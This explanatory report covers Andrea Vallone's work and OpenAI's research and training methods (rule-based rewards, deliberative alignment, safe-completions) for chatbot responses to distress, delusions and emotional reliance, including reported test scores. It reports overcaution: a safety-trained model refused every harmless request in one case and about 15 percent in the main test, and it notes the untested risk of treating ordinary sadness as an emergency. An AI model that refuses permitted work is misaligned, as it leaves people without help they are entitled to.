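# Andrea Vallone's work on how chatbots should respond to mental-health crises and emotional reliance

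## Who Andrea Vallone is and the question she worked on

Andrea Vallone is an AI safety researcher who works on how chatbots should behave in sensitive conversations, especially when a user shows signs of mental distress or has come to rely on the chatbot emotionally. She spent three years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where she built the model policy team. In January 2026, news outlets reported her move to Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude.

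There is little public information about Vallone. Field (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, an article for The Verge, that Vallone worked on how best to deploy GPT-4, OpenAI's reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and GPT-5. She also helped develop training processes for safety techniques such as rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* credits her with founding the model policy team. Neither article distinguishes her contributions from her colleagues'. Her name is on three papers about training methods, but OpenAI published most of its work on distress and reliance under the company's name, so she did not necessarily write the documents that came out while she led the research.

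### What a model policy is

A model policy is a set of written rules for how a model should respond to one kind of request or situation. Policies for responding to users in distress are harder to write than some others.

Suppose a man has talked with a chatbot every evening for two months. One night he writes that he has not slept for three days, that his colleagues are passing messages about him through the office playlist, and that the chatbot is the only one left he can talk to. The chatbot could decline to discuss this and explain that it is not a therapist, which avoids bad advice but leaves him alone. It could comfort him, but comfort that treats the playlist story as true may strengthen a delusion. If it tells him the story is false, he may decide that the chatbot is part of the plot. It could give him the number of a crisis line, but he has said nothing about wanting to die and may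 feel dismissed. If it just keeps talking with him, he will probably come back tomorrow and be a little less likely to call family or friends.

Policy writers have to choose among these responses or combine them in some order. They also have to specify what evidence should decide the choice, including whether one strange message is enough and whether the two months of evenings count. His remark about having nobody else suggests emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Frequent or friendly use does not meet that definition by itself, so the policy needs a way to tell the two apart using only text.

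An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, lists mental health among the team's focus areas, along with catastrophic risk, teen safety and multimodal safety. The job itself covers chemical and biological risks, but its duties show how written rules shape a model's behavior. Staff develop taxonomies, which in the mental-health work are detailed guides to one kind of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses to it. These guides inform the data used to train the model, the tests that measure its behavior and the systems that monitor it for safety problems. A vague policy can therefore lead to vague training signals and to tests that nobody can score consistently.

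Chatbot responses to people in distress are hard to score. In material on its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic says that most behaviors can be judged from a single answer, but a person in distress may not mention self-harm until late in a long conversation. In its example, a user asks about losing weight, and advice on diet and exercise may be reasonable by itself but harmful if the user has earlier described disordered eating.

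### How new the question was

Vallone's main public statement about this work is a LinkedIn post from late 2025, which Field quotes. She wrote that over the previous year she had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or "early indications of mental health distress", a question she said had "almost no established precedents".

The claim is too strong if taken broadly. Clinicians and crisis-line counselors have long had procedures for asking about suicidal thoughts, judging how urgent the danger is and referring people to emergency care. Newsrooms have a convention for the subject too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) opens with a notice telling readers in crisis to call or text 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The system card for GPT-4o, a safety report OpenAI published in August 2024, had already discussed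 emotional reliance as a risk, particularly for a model that could hold a spoken conversation.

But these precedents only partly apply to chatbots. Someone who calls a crisis line has already decided that something is wrong, and the counselor knows what the call is about, has colleagues to consult, and eventually ends the call. A general-purpose chatbot also helps the same person with taxes and recipes, may see distress mentioned only in passing, and is still available after the conversation ends. Crisis procedures are also less useful for the "early indications" in Vallone's post, where there may be no emergency.

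Her description holds up better on that narrower question. Anthropic describes the industry as still working towards clear standards for users who seek companionship from a model or turn to one in a crisis. Measurement also lagged. In September 2026, most of a year after Vallone left the company, OpenAI released a test of mental-health conversations built with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI acknowledged that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents the test as a way to cover the wider range, including everyday stress and difficult relationships.

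### The OpenAI and MIT studies of March 2025

The largest body of evidence available to OpenAI during the year Vallone described came from two studies it ran with the MIT Media Lab, one on how people were already using ChatGPT and the other a randomized trial. Vallone's name is not on either paper.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. One checks whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey". Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence, and the more specific ones run only when a related broad one has found something. The team made roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, which no human read.

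Phang and colleagues studied users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups. Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, but they varied widely. Of about 6,000 power users who mostly used English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also tended to show more of these emotional cues, though that comparison included only about 400 people.

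Averages can therefore miss the problem, since a change that harms a few heavy users could leave the overall figures unchanged. The method also cannot show causation. Over three months, most power users' patterns stayed level or declined, while a small group showed more and more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

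The trial was meant to give better evidence about cause and effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, making nine groups of roughly 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence is similar to emotional reliance but narrower, covering distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

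In the March 2025 version, participants using either voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end than those using text, once the analysis controlled for time spent. The advantage faded among people who talked for longer. That analysis warrants caution because the assigned condition affected time spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35. Controlling for something the treatment changed can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect. In a later revision, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

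The pattern that held up was that participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, with more signs of problematic use. But they chose how much to talk, and people who were less sociable at the start tended to use the chatbot longer (a weak correlation, r = -0.09). The link between longer use and a decline in socializing was stronger, at r = -0.217, but still accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the most active averaged under 28, so the results don't cover people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

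The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants' loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

The studies compared voices and topics, so they leave open the central choices in drafting a model policy. Neither compared a model that sent people to a crisis line with one that kept talking, or gentle correction of a false belief with blunt correction. Phang and colleagues did not directly study vulnerable users, and both studies excluded people who reported being under 18.

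Even the finding on heavy use does not translate into a rule. If long conversations make people lonelier, a model should perhaps encourage them to stop, but if loneliness leads people to have long conversations, cutting them off could take away something that helps. Phang and colleagues concede that it is hard to distinguish a model that pushes a user into emotional use from one that goes along with what the user already wanted. They also could not clearly separate support from manipulation, because a model that urges a discouraged learner to keep at a new language is also trying to change that person's preferences, though only to serve a goal the learner chose.

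OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the joint summary of the two studies, reports that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, so a colder manner is not an obvious remedy either. The summary also calls for more research on causes "to guide policy and product decisions". OpenAI still had to write its policies, and in October 2025 it published an update on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations.

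### The move to Anthropic

A month after that update, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relayed WIRED's report that Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of 2025. On 15 January 2026, Field reported that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. She works there under Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That was Leike's reason for leaving. News coverage and web searches turn up no public explanation from Vallone. She left amid lawsuits over ChatGPT's responses to users in distress, but the timing does not establish why she left.

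In a LinkedIn post on 15 January, she wrote that in her new job she would focus on alignment and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) "to shape Claude's behavior in novel contexts". It is unclear from this wording whether those contexts include distress and reliance, but both would fit the team's work. The team's web page, Anthropic's *Alignment*, lists methods and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with work on the persona Claude should have.

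Six days after Field's article, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its main statement of the values and behavior it intends for its models. Vallone, who had only just joined Anthropic, is not a named author, though the document also credits "many other contributors". Web and news searches up to early December 2026, which were not exhaustive, found no later post, talk or Anthropic paper under her name.

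## Three training methods she co-wrote

Vallone co-wrote three OpenAI papers that describe ways to train a chatbot to follow a written policy. She is fifth of ten authors on the paper about rule-based rewards, eighth of fifteen on the one about deliberative alignment, and sixth of seven on the one about safe-completions. None of the three is mainly about distress.

All three methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. How much a policy influences the model therefore depends largely on how well the reward reflects it.

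### Rule-based rewards

In the standard method, human raters ranked answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions became the reward. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described two problems with this method. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers to self-harm requests favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. In another case, the ratings for harmless requests included too few refusals marked as bad, and the resulting model refused every harmless request in the test set. The team had to correct the data and train the model again.

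Their alternative starts from two written policies, a content policy that sorts requests into categories and a behavior policy that sets the kind of answer each category should get. A request for malware gets a "hard refusal", which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for a story about a character's suicide gets a full answer. If a user expresses a wish to die or asks for suicide methods, the model should give a "soft refusal" that acknowledges the person's feelings, gently encourages them to seek help and declines to provide methods.

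The researchers then break these policies into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". They ask a separate language model, the grader, whether each proposition is true, and record the probability it assigns to "yes". Mu and colleagues used narrow questions because they found that language models are more accurate when answering them than when applying a long policy all at once.

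The total reward adds these judgments to the ordinary reward model's score:

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

Here p is the conversation so far and c is the model's answer. R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is usually the grader's probability that proposition i is true, and w_i is that proposition's weight.

Suppose a user says he wants to die and asks for a method. Answer A acknowledges how he feels, suggests talking to a mental-health professional and declines to give a method. Answer B gives part of what he asked for. The numbers below are invented.

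| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | +1.0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Encourages professional help | +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Contains disallowed content | −3.0 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Rule term (weights × probabilities, summed) | | 1.61 | −2.32 |
| Helpfulness score, R_rm | | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Total reward, R_tot | | 2.81 | −0.32 |

The helpfulness score alone favors B, because B does more of what the user asked. The rule term reverses the ranking.

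The researchers do not have to guess the weights. For each prompt, they have a model write four answers of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty on each pair of answers:

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse answer) − R_tot(better answer))

The penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the penalty would be 1 + 2.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 without the rule term, and it is zero with it. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

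People still have to check the grader. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and used them to refine the grader's questions. On those answers, the smallest grader had an average accuracy of about 44 percent, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 94 percent. Accuracy on new conversations could be lower, since the team tuned the questions on those same answers.

In the main test, Mu and colleagues compared a model trained with rule-based rewards, one trained on human safety ratings and a "helpful-only" model trained without safety data. They used an F1 score that combines the share of answers without disallowed content and the share of harmless requests the model did not refuse. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and the model trained on human ratings 91.7. This last model gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about 15 percent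 of harmless requests.

These figures don't measure how well the model answers people in distress. The test had 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal, but none that called for a soft refusal. Mu and colleagues also report that their default settings produced poor soft-refusal style. They improved it by increasing the number of self-harm prompts in training from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number.

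Some of the rules for self-harm are also questionable. They penalize an answer for asking the user for more information or providing resources. In one sample, the researchers marked an answer down because it included a US hotline number. That avoids the mistake their raters had made, but a crisis counselor would ask questions, and a user in the United States might need the number. Mu and colleagues call their content policy a simplified example that does not reflect any real policy, so ChatGPT did not necessarily follow these rules, though the method would enforce them if they were used.

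According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the method had been part of the company's safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with rule-based rewards is not shown the policy and learns what the policy requires only from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a way to teach the policy's text to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in a chain of thought.

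Training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a set of requests along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and saves the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. It removes the policy text from the saved examples and trains the model on the rest. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in front of it.
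4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning, again with a reward model that can see the policy.

People write the policy, but they do not have to write or label the answers.

In OpenAI's example of the result, a user writes in a simple code to ask for an untraceable way to take payments so that the police can't find him. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the message, identifies it as an attempt to get around its rules, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and decides to refuse.

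OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. It reported that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Earlier safety training had often improved one and worsened the other, as it did with the human-feedback model in the rule-based rewards paper.

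Outside commentators liked the method but noted how much it depends on the policy. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a great technique for reducing a model's mistakes within a fixed written framework, provided the framework is right and the model is already well aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* mainly concludes from the paper that people should think harder about what the specification says. If a policy tells the model to give a distressed user a crisis number and end the conversation, better reasoning will make the model do that more reliably.

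Later work also found limits to how deeply the training changes a model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used a version of the method to transfer safety reasoning from larger models to six small open ones. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time, so whether a user got a safe answer depended partly on chance.

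Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to the models as they were before safety training. When a model gave an unsafe answer, its internal state tended to be closer to the original model's. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks. It also lowered math scores by about 8 percent and general knowledge scores by about 11 percent. These were small models learning from a different model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained o1 on reasoning from its own kind of model. The size of the problem may therefore be different in o1.

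OpenAI has acknowledged a related weakness. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why its models still depart from the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave. One is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI writes that deliberative alignment helps with this but is "not a complete solution".

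### Safe-completions

By 2025, OpenAI was still training its models largely to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The o3 model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem. It refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording, though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

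Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. It builds on deliberative alignment, but the model first learns three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

r = h · s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. Severe policy violations get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get a score between 0 and 1.

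Suppose the policy allows only general information on a topic. A detailed answer might get h = 0.9 and s = 0.1 (all scores here are invented), for a reward of 0.09. A general overview might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, barely more than the unsafe detailed answer.

The earlier formula adds helpfulness to a rule term, so a very high helpfulness score can outweigh a violation if the weights are too small. Multiplying the scores also removes this risk, because a safety score of zero makes the reward zero however helpful the answer is.

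An answer can earn a high helpfulness score, h, either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Indirect helpfulness is the part of the method most relevant to Vallone's question about distress. A model can't safely give a suicidal person the instructions he asks for, but it can still earn a high reward by responding to his situation.

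The new reward required a new policy. OpenAI's old rules on illicit behavior depended on whether the user was seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new rules depend on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so the model can describe common car-theft tactics in broad terms but can't give a usable plan. Yuan and colleagues describe this change only for illicit behavior.

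They tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, generating four answers to each prompt with each model. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than the other model's.

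The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. This is weaker evidence for the training method because the two models also differed in design, training data and general ability.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 percent. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings do not simply reflect the company's rules.

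### How well the methods fit distress and reliance

The safe-completion tests did not cover self-harm or emotional reliance. Yuan and colleagues sorted their prompts into four categories: illicit behavior (67 percent), hate (14 percent), sensitive information (10 percent) and erotic content (9 percent). OpenAI may have used the method on self-harm prompts when it trained GPT-5, but the paper's results don't show how well it worked on them.

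The test's helpfulness scale is also poorly suited to users in distress. An answer that improves the user's well-being without directly helping with the request gets 2 points out of 4, while one that partly answers the question gets 3. That may be reasonable when someone wants help with computer security, but when someone asks how to stop eating, the best answer may well be one that ignores the question and attends to their well-being.

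A larger limitation is that all three methods enforce a policy that somebody else has to write. Mu and colleagues assume the relevant people have already agreed on one and treat policy design as "out of scope". For some requests, the basic rule is fairly clear. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by simply following a user's request. It is much harder to write a rule for the man in the earlier example, who believes his colleagues are sending messages through the office playlist and asks for nothing dangerous.

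Parts of such a rule would suit a grader because they can be written as yes-or-no propositions about a single answer, like "The answer treats the playlist messages as real." But the grader in the rule-based rewards paper was less reliable on some softer judgments. Its largest version was 98 percent accurate at recognizing an apology that acknowledged the user's emotional state, compared with 88 percent for gentle encouragement to seek help.

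Emotional reliance is harder still, because it can develop through many answers that are each harmless. Suppose the man's chatbot gives him a warm, sensible reply every evening, with h = 0.9 and s = 1. Each reply still gets a reward of 0.9 after sixty evenings, even if he has stopped calling his friends. The helpfulness grader in the safe-completions paper is also instructed to grade only the last reply.

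The formulas don't make this unavoidable. In the rule-based reward, p stands for the conversation so far, so a grader could check whether the latest answer encourages a user to drop plans with friends that he mentioned an hour ago. But somebody would have to write that rule and collect long conversations to train on. If the user starts a new conversation each evening, the grader would also need a record of the earlier ones. OpenAI began writing such rules in the taxonomies behind its October 2025 update.

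## OpenAI's October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to a version of GPT-5 with further training in how to answer people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from 27 October, describes the update. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI is the only listed author, and the post does not name Vallone, though its subject is the research she said she had led over the previous year.

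The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. Define the problem. Staff map out the types of harm that could occur.
2. Measure it. They use tests, data from real conversations and user research to find out where the risks arise.
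3. Validate the approach. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. Mitigate the risks. OpenAI trains the model further and changes the product around it.
5. Keep measuring and iterating. Staff check whether the changes made answers safer, and revise them where needed.

OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to train the model and to score it. A mistake in a taxonomy is therefore hard to notice, because a model that has learned the wrong behavior will get a high score for it. The outside review in the third step is the main protection against this.

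The post summarizes the taxonomies but does not reproduce them. The emotional-reliance taxonomy separates healthy engagement from signs of concern, such as an exclusive attachment to the model. The mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, and milder signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

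The man who hears messages in the office playlist could fall under both taxonomies, because his sleeplessness and his belief about the messages are possible signs of mania or psychosis. The model would have to encourage him to contact other people even though he believes some of them are plotting against him.

OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries for clinical advice. More than 170 of them contributed to this work in at least one of four ways: writing ideal answers, analyzing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. Because the total combines all four, it doesn't show how many of them reviewed the policies or agreed with them.

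OpenAI revised the Model Spec on the day it published the post. Under the revision, the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected to distress, respond safely and empathetically to possible delusions or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI describes these as longstanding goals that it has made more explicit. It acknowledges in the Model Spec that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the new wording is better evidence of what the company wanted than of how ChatGPT behaved.

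### Two sample replies

The post includes a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. OpenAI says it aims to encourage "real-world connection". The company does not explain the reply line by line, but the purpose of each part is fairly easy to infer.

The reply begins by thanking the user and saying it's good to hear that they enjoy the conversations, which avoids shaming them for what they just admitted. It then sets a limit on the chatbot's role, which is to add to what other people give the user and "not replace them". It also gives reasons to spend time with people, who can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that text on a screen can't. An offer to talk at any time makes the limit feel less like a rejection. The reply ends by asking what makes these conversations easier than talking to people. The answer might reveal a problem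 the model could help with, such as shyness or a recent argument.

Some of this may work against the aim. A chatbot that is always available is easier to turn to than a friend, and a closing question invites the user to keep chatting. The warm tone could also strengthen the attachment. Heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the update, commented that the reply could have been much more neutral. But someone who already finds people difficult might take a neutral reply as one more rejection. OpenAI's post reports no test comparing warmer and cooler replies.

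The other sample reply, which is closer to the playlist case, responds to a user who writes late in a long conversation that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. It acknowledges the user's fear but states plainly that no outside force can do this. It offers a grounding exercise, in which the user names things they can see, touch and hear and then breathes slowly. It also suggests talking to a professional, a doctor or someone they trust, and gives the 988 number.

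The reply is a reasonable way to comfort someone without endorsing a delusion, but it attributes the experience to stress and anxiety and recommends a doctor only if the thoughts keep frightening the user. The belief that someone is inserting thoughts into one's mind is a recognized symptom of psychosis and may need prompt medical attention.

### The results OpenAI reported

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
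|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same share of 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer undesired answers in production traffic than the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
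| Automated score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

Heise used the figure of 800 million weekly users. The three groups overlap because one person can show signs of both suicidal thinking and emotional reliance, so the total is less than 3 million. The groups consist of people whose messages contained possible signs, which do not amount to a diagnosis.

The reductions in production traffic are relative to earlier failure rates, which the post does not give. If the August model failed in 10 percent of the relevant conversations, a 65 percent reduction would bring the rate down to 3.5 percent. If it failed in 40 percent, the new rate would be 14 percent. Heise misread the reductions as meaning that more than 20 percent of answers still fell short of OpenAI's standard. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction also includes the effect of other safeguards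 that OpenAI introduced with the new model, so better training may account for only part of it.

### Why rare conversations are hard to count

OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates could change significantly, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have large effects. Its estimate for psychosis and mania, for example, is 1 message in 10,000.

Suppose a detector checks a million messages, of which 100 are true cases. It has 99 percent sensitivity, so it catches 99 of the 100. It also has 99 percent specificity, so it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 messages, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, or about 1 percent, are correct. Counting the flags would make such messages seem about 100 times as common as they are.

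A specificity of 99.99 percent would cut the false flags to about 100, and roughly half of all flags would then be correct. But if specificity fell to 99.98 percent, the number of flags would rise by half without any change in what users wrote. OpenAI does not give the accuracy of its detectors in the post, but acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

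A detector is probably more likely to miss a user who only hints at suicide than one who states a plan. The improvements in production traffic may therefore be weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to people whose distress is hardest to recognize.

### What the test scores measure

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the other comparisons used the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the original GPT-5 already gave over 25 percent fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. Some of the clinicians' 39 percent improvement may therefore date from before the October update. The figures come from different measurements, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the update's effect.

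The automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. On the mental-health test, the share of failing answers dropped from 73 percent to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. One would expect the opposite, since the clinicians compared the new model with an older and apparently worse model than the automated tests did.

The choice of test conversations could explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes these offline evaluations as built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The August model was therefore likely to score badly, and its 27 percent score does not mean that it mishandled 73 percent of ordinary conversations about mental health. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad answers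 from past models, so a model has to break that pattern to pass.

Another likely reason is that OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and built the grader that checks whether it did. In the addendum, OpenAI reports mental-health and reliance scores that match those in the post, but calls the measure not_unsafe. The post calls it compliance with "desired behavior", which sounds like a higher standard than avoiding disallowed content. For self-harm, the addendum gives two tests, on which the model went from 87.4 to 93.3 percent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent, so the post's 77 and 91 percent must come from a different test.

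In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to a later model's scores. He wrote that they measure only whether the model broke the policy, not whether the answer helps or harms the user, which he said matters most.

Clinicians can judge that more directly, but they often disagree. When OpenAI's experts rated the same answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two people who each approved 70 percent of answers at random would agree 58 percent of the time. A score of 97 percent for emotional reliance therefore shows that the answers closely matched OpenAI's written standard, but clinicians can still disagree about whether an answer is desirable.

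Neither document measures the opposite error, in which the model treats ordinary sadness as an emergency or lectures a user who simply enjoys chatting. A model could make this error often and still score well on these tests.

OpenAI also tested long conversations that it had selected because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable. According to the Model Spec, a conversation may become too long for the model to process, and the system then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. In ChatGPT, this could remove a warning sign from early in the conversation before it becomes important.

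### The tests in later models

OpenAI promised to make emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies part of its standard safety testing. It continued to publish scores in 2026 but changed the tests over time. This table gives the scores for ChatGPT's everyday models, from the system card released with each one.

| Card | Model | Test conversations | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
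|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (October) | Fixed | 92.6% | 97.6% | 93.3% (intent), 89.0% (instructions) |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Fixed | 88.3% | 94.5% | 90.9% (intent), 95.0% (instructions) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Fixed | 99.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Simulated | 98.5% | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Simulated | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
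| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly worse than the October model on both mental health and reliance. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, also slipped on reliance, from 81.2 to 78.5 percent. It improved on mental health, from a low 46.6 percent to 68.4 percent. The October update had been for the default model, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 was still far behind that model on mental health.

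OpenAI also ran early trials with live users, and the results sometimes differed from the offline ones. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on reliance, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking was better on reliance, with high confidence, even though its offline score had dropped. The following month, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had reversed most of the declines, although the Instant version's reliance score was slightly lower again.

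By then the mental-health test had little room left to show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The old tests graded only the final answer. The new ones grade every answer and report the share that follows the policy, which can catch problems that appear midway through a conversation. This scoring can also make a serious failure look small, because one dangerous answer among twenty lowers that conversation's score by only 5 percentage points.

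Scores from different system cards can't be reliably compared, even when the test has the same name. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 50.7 percent on reliance in the October addendum and 68.8 percent in the GPT-5.1 card 16 days later. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1 percent on simulated self-harm conversations in its own card, 92.4 percent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and 81.6 percent in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update. In the August update, OpenAI notes that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and advises against comparing new results with those in older cards.

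Comparisons within one card are safer, and some show a decline. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the self-harm score was 93.7 percent, down from 97.7 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable answers during its live experiments, but it had said of the GPT-5.1 trials that such small experiments give very uncertain results for rare events.

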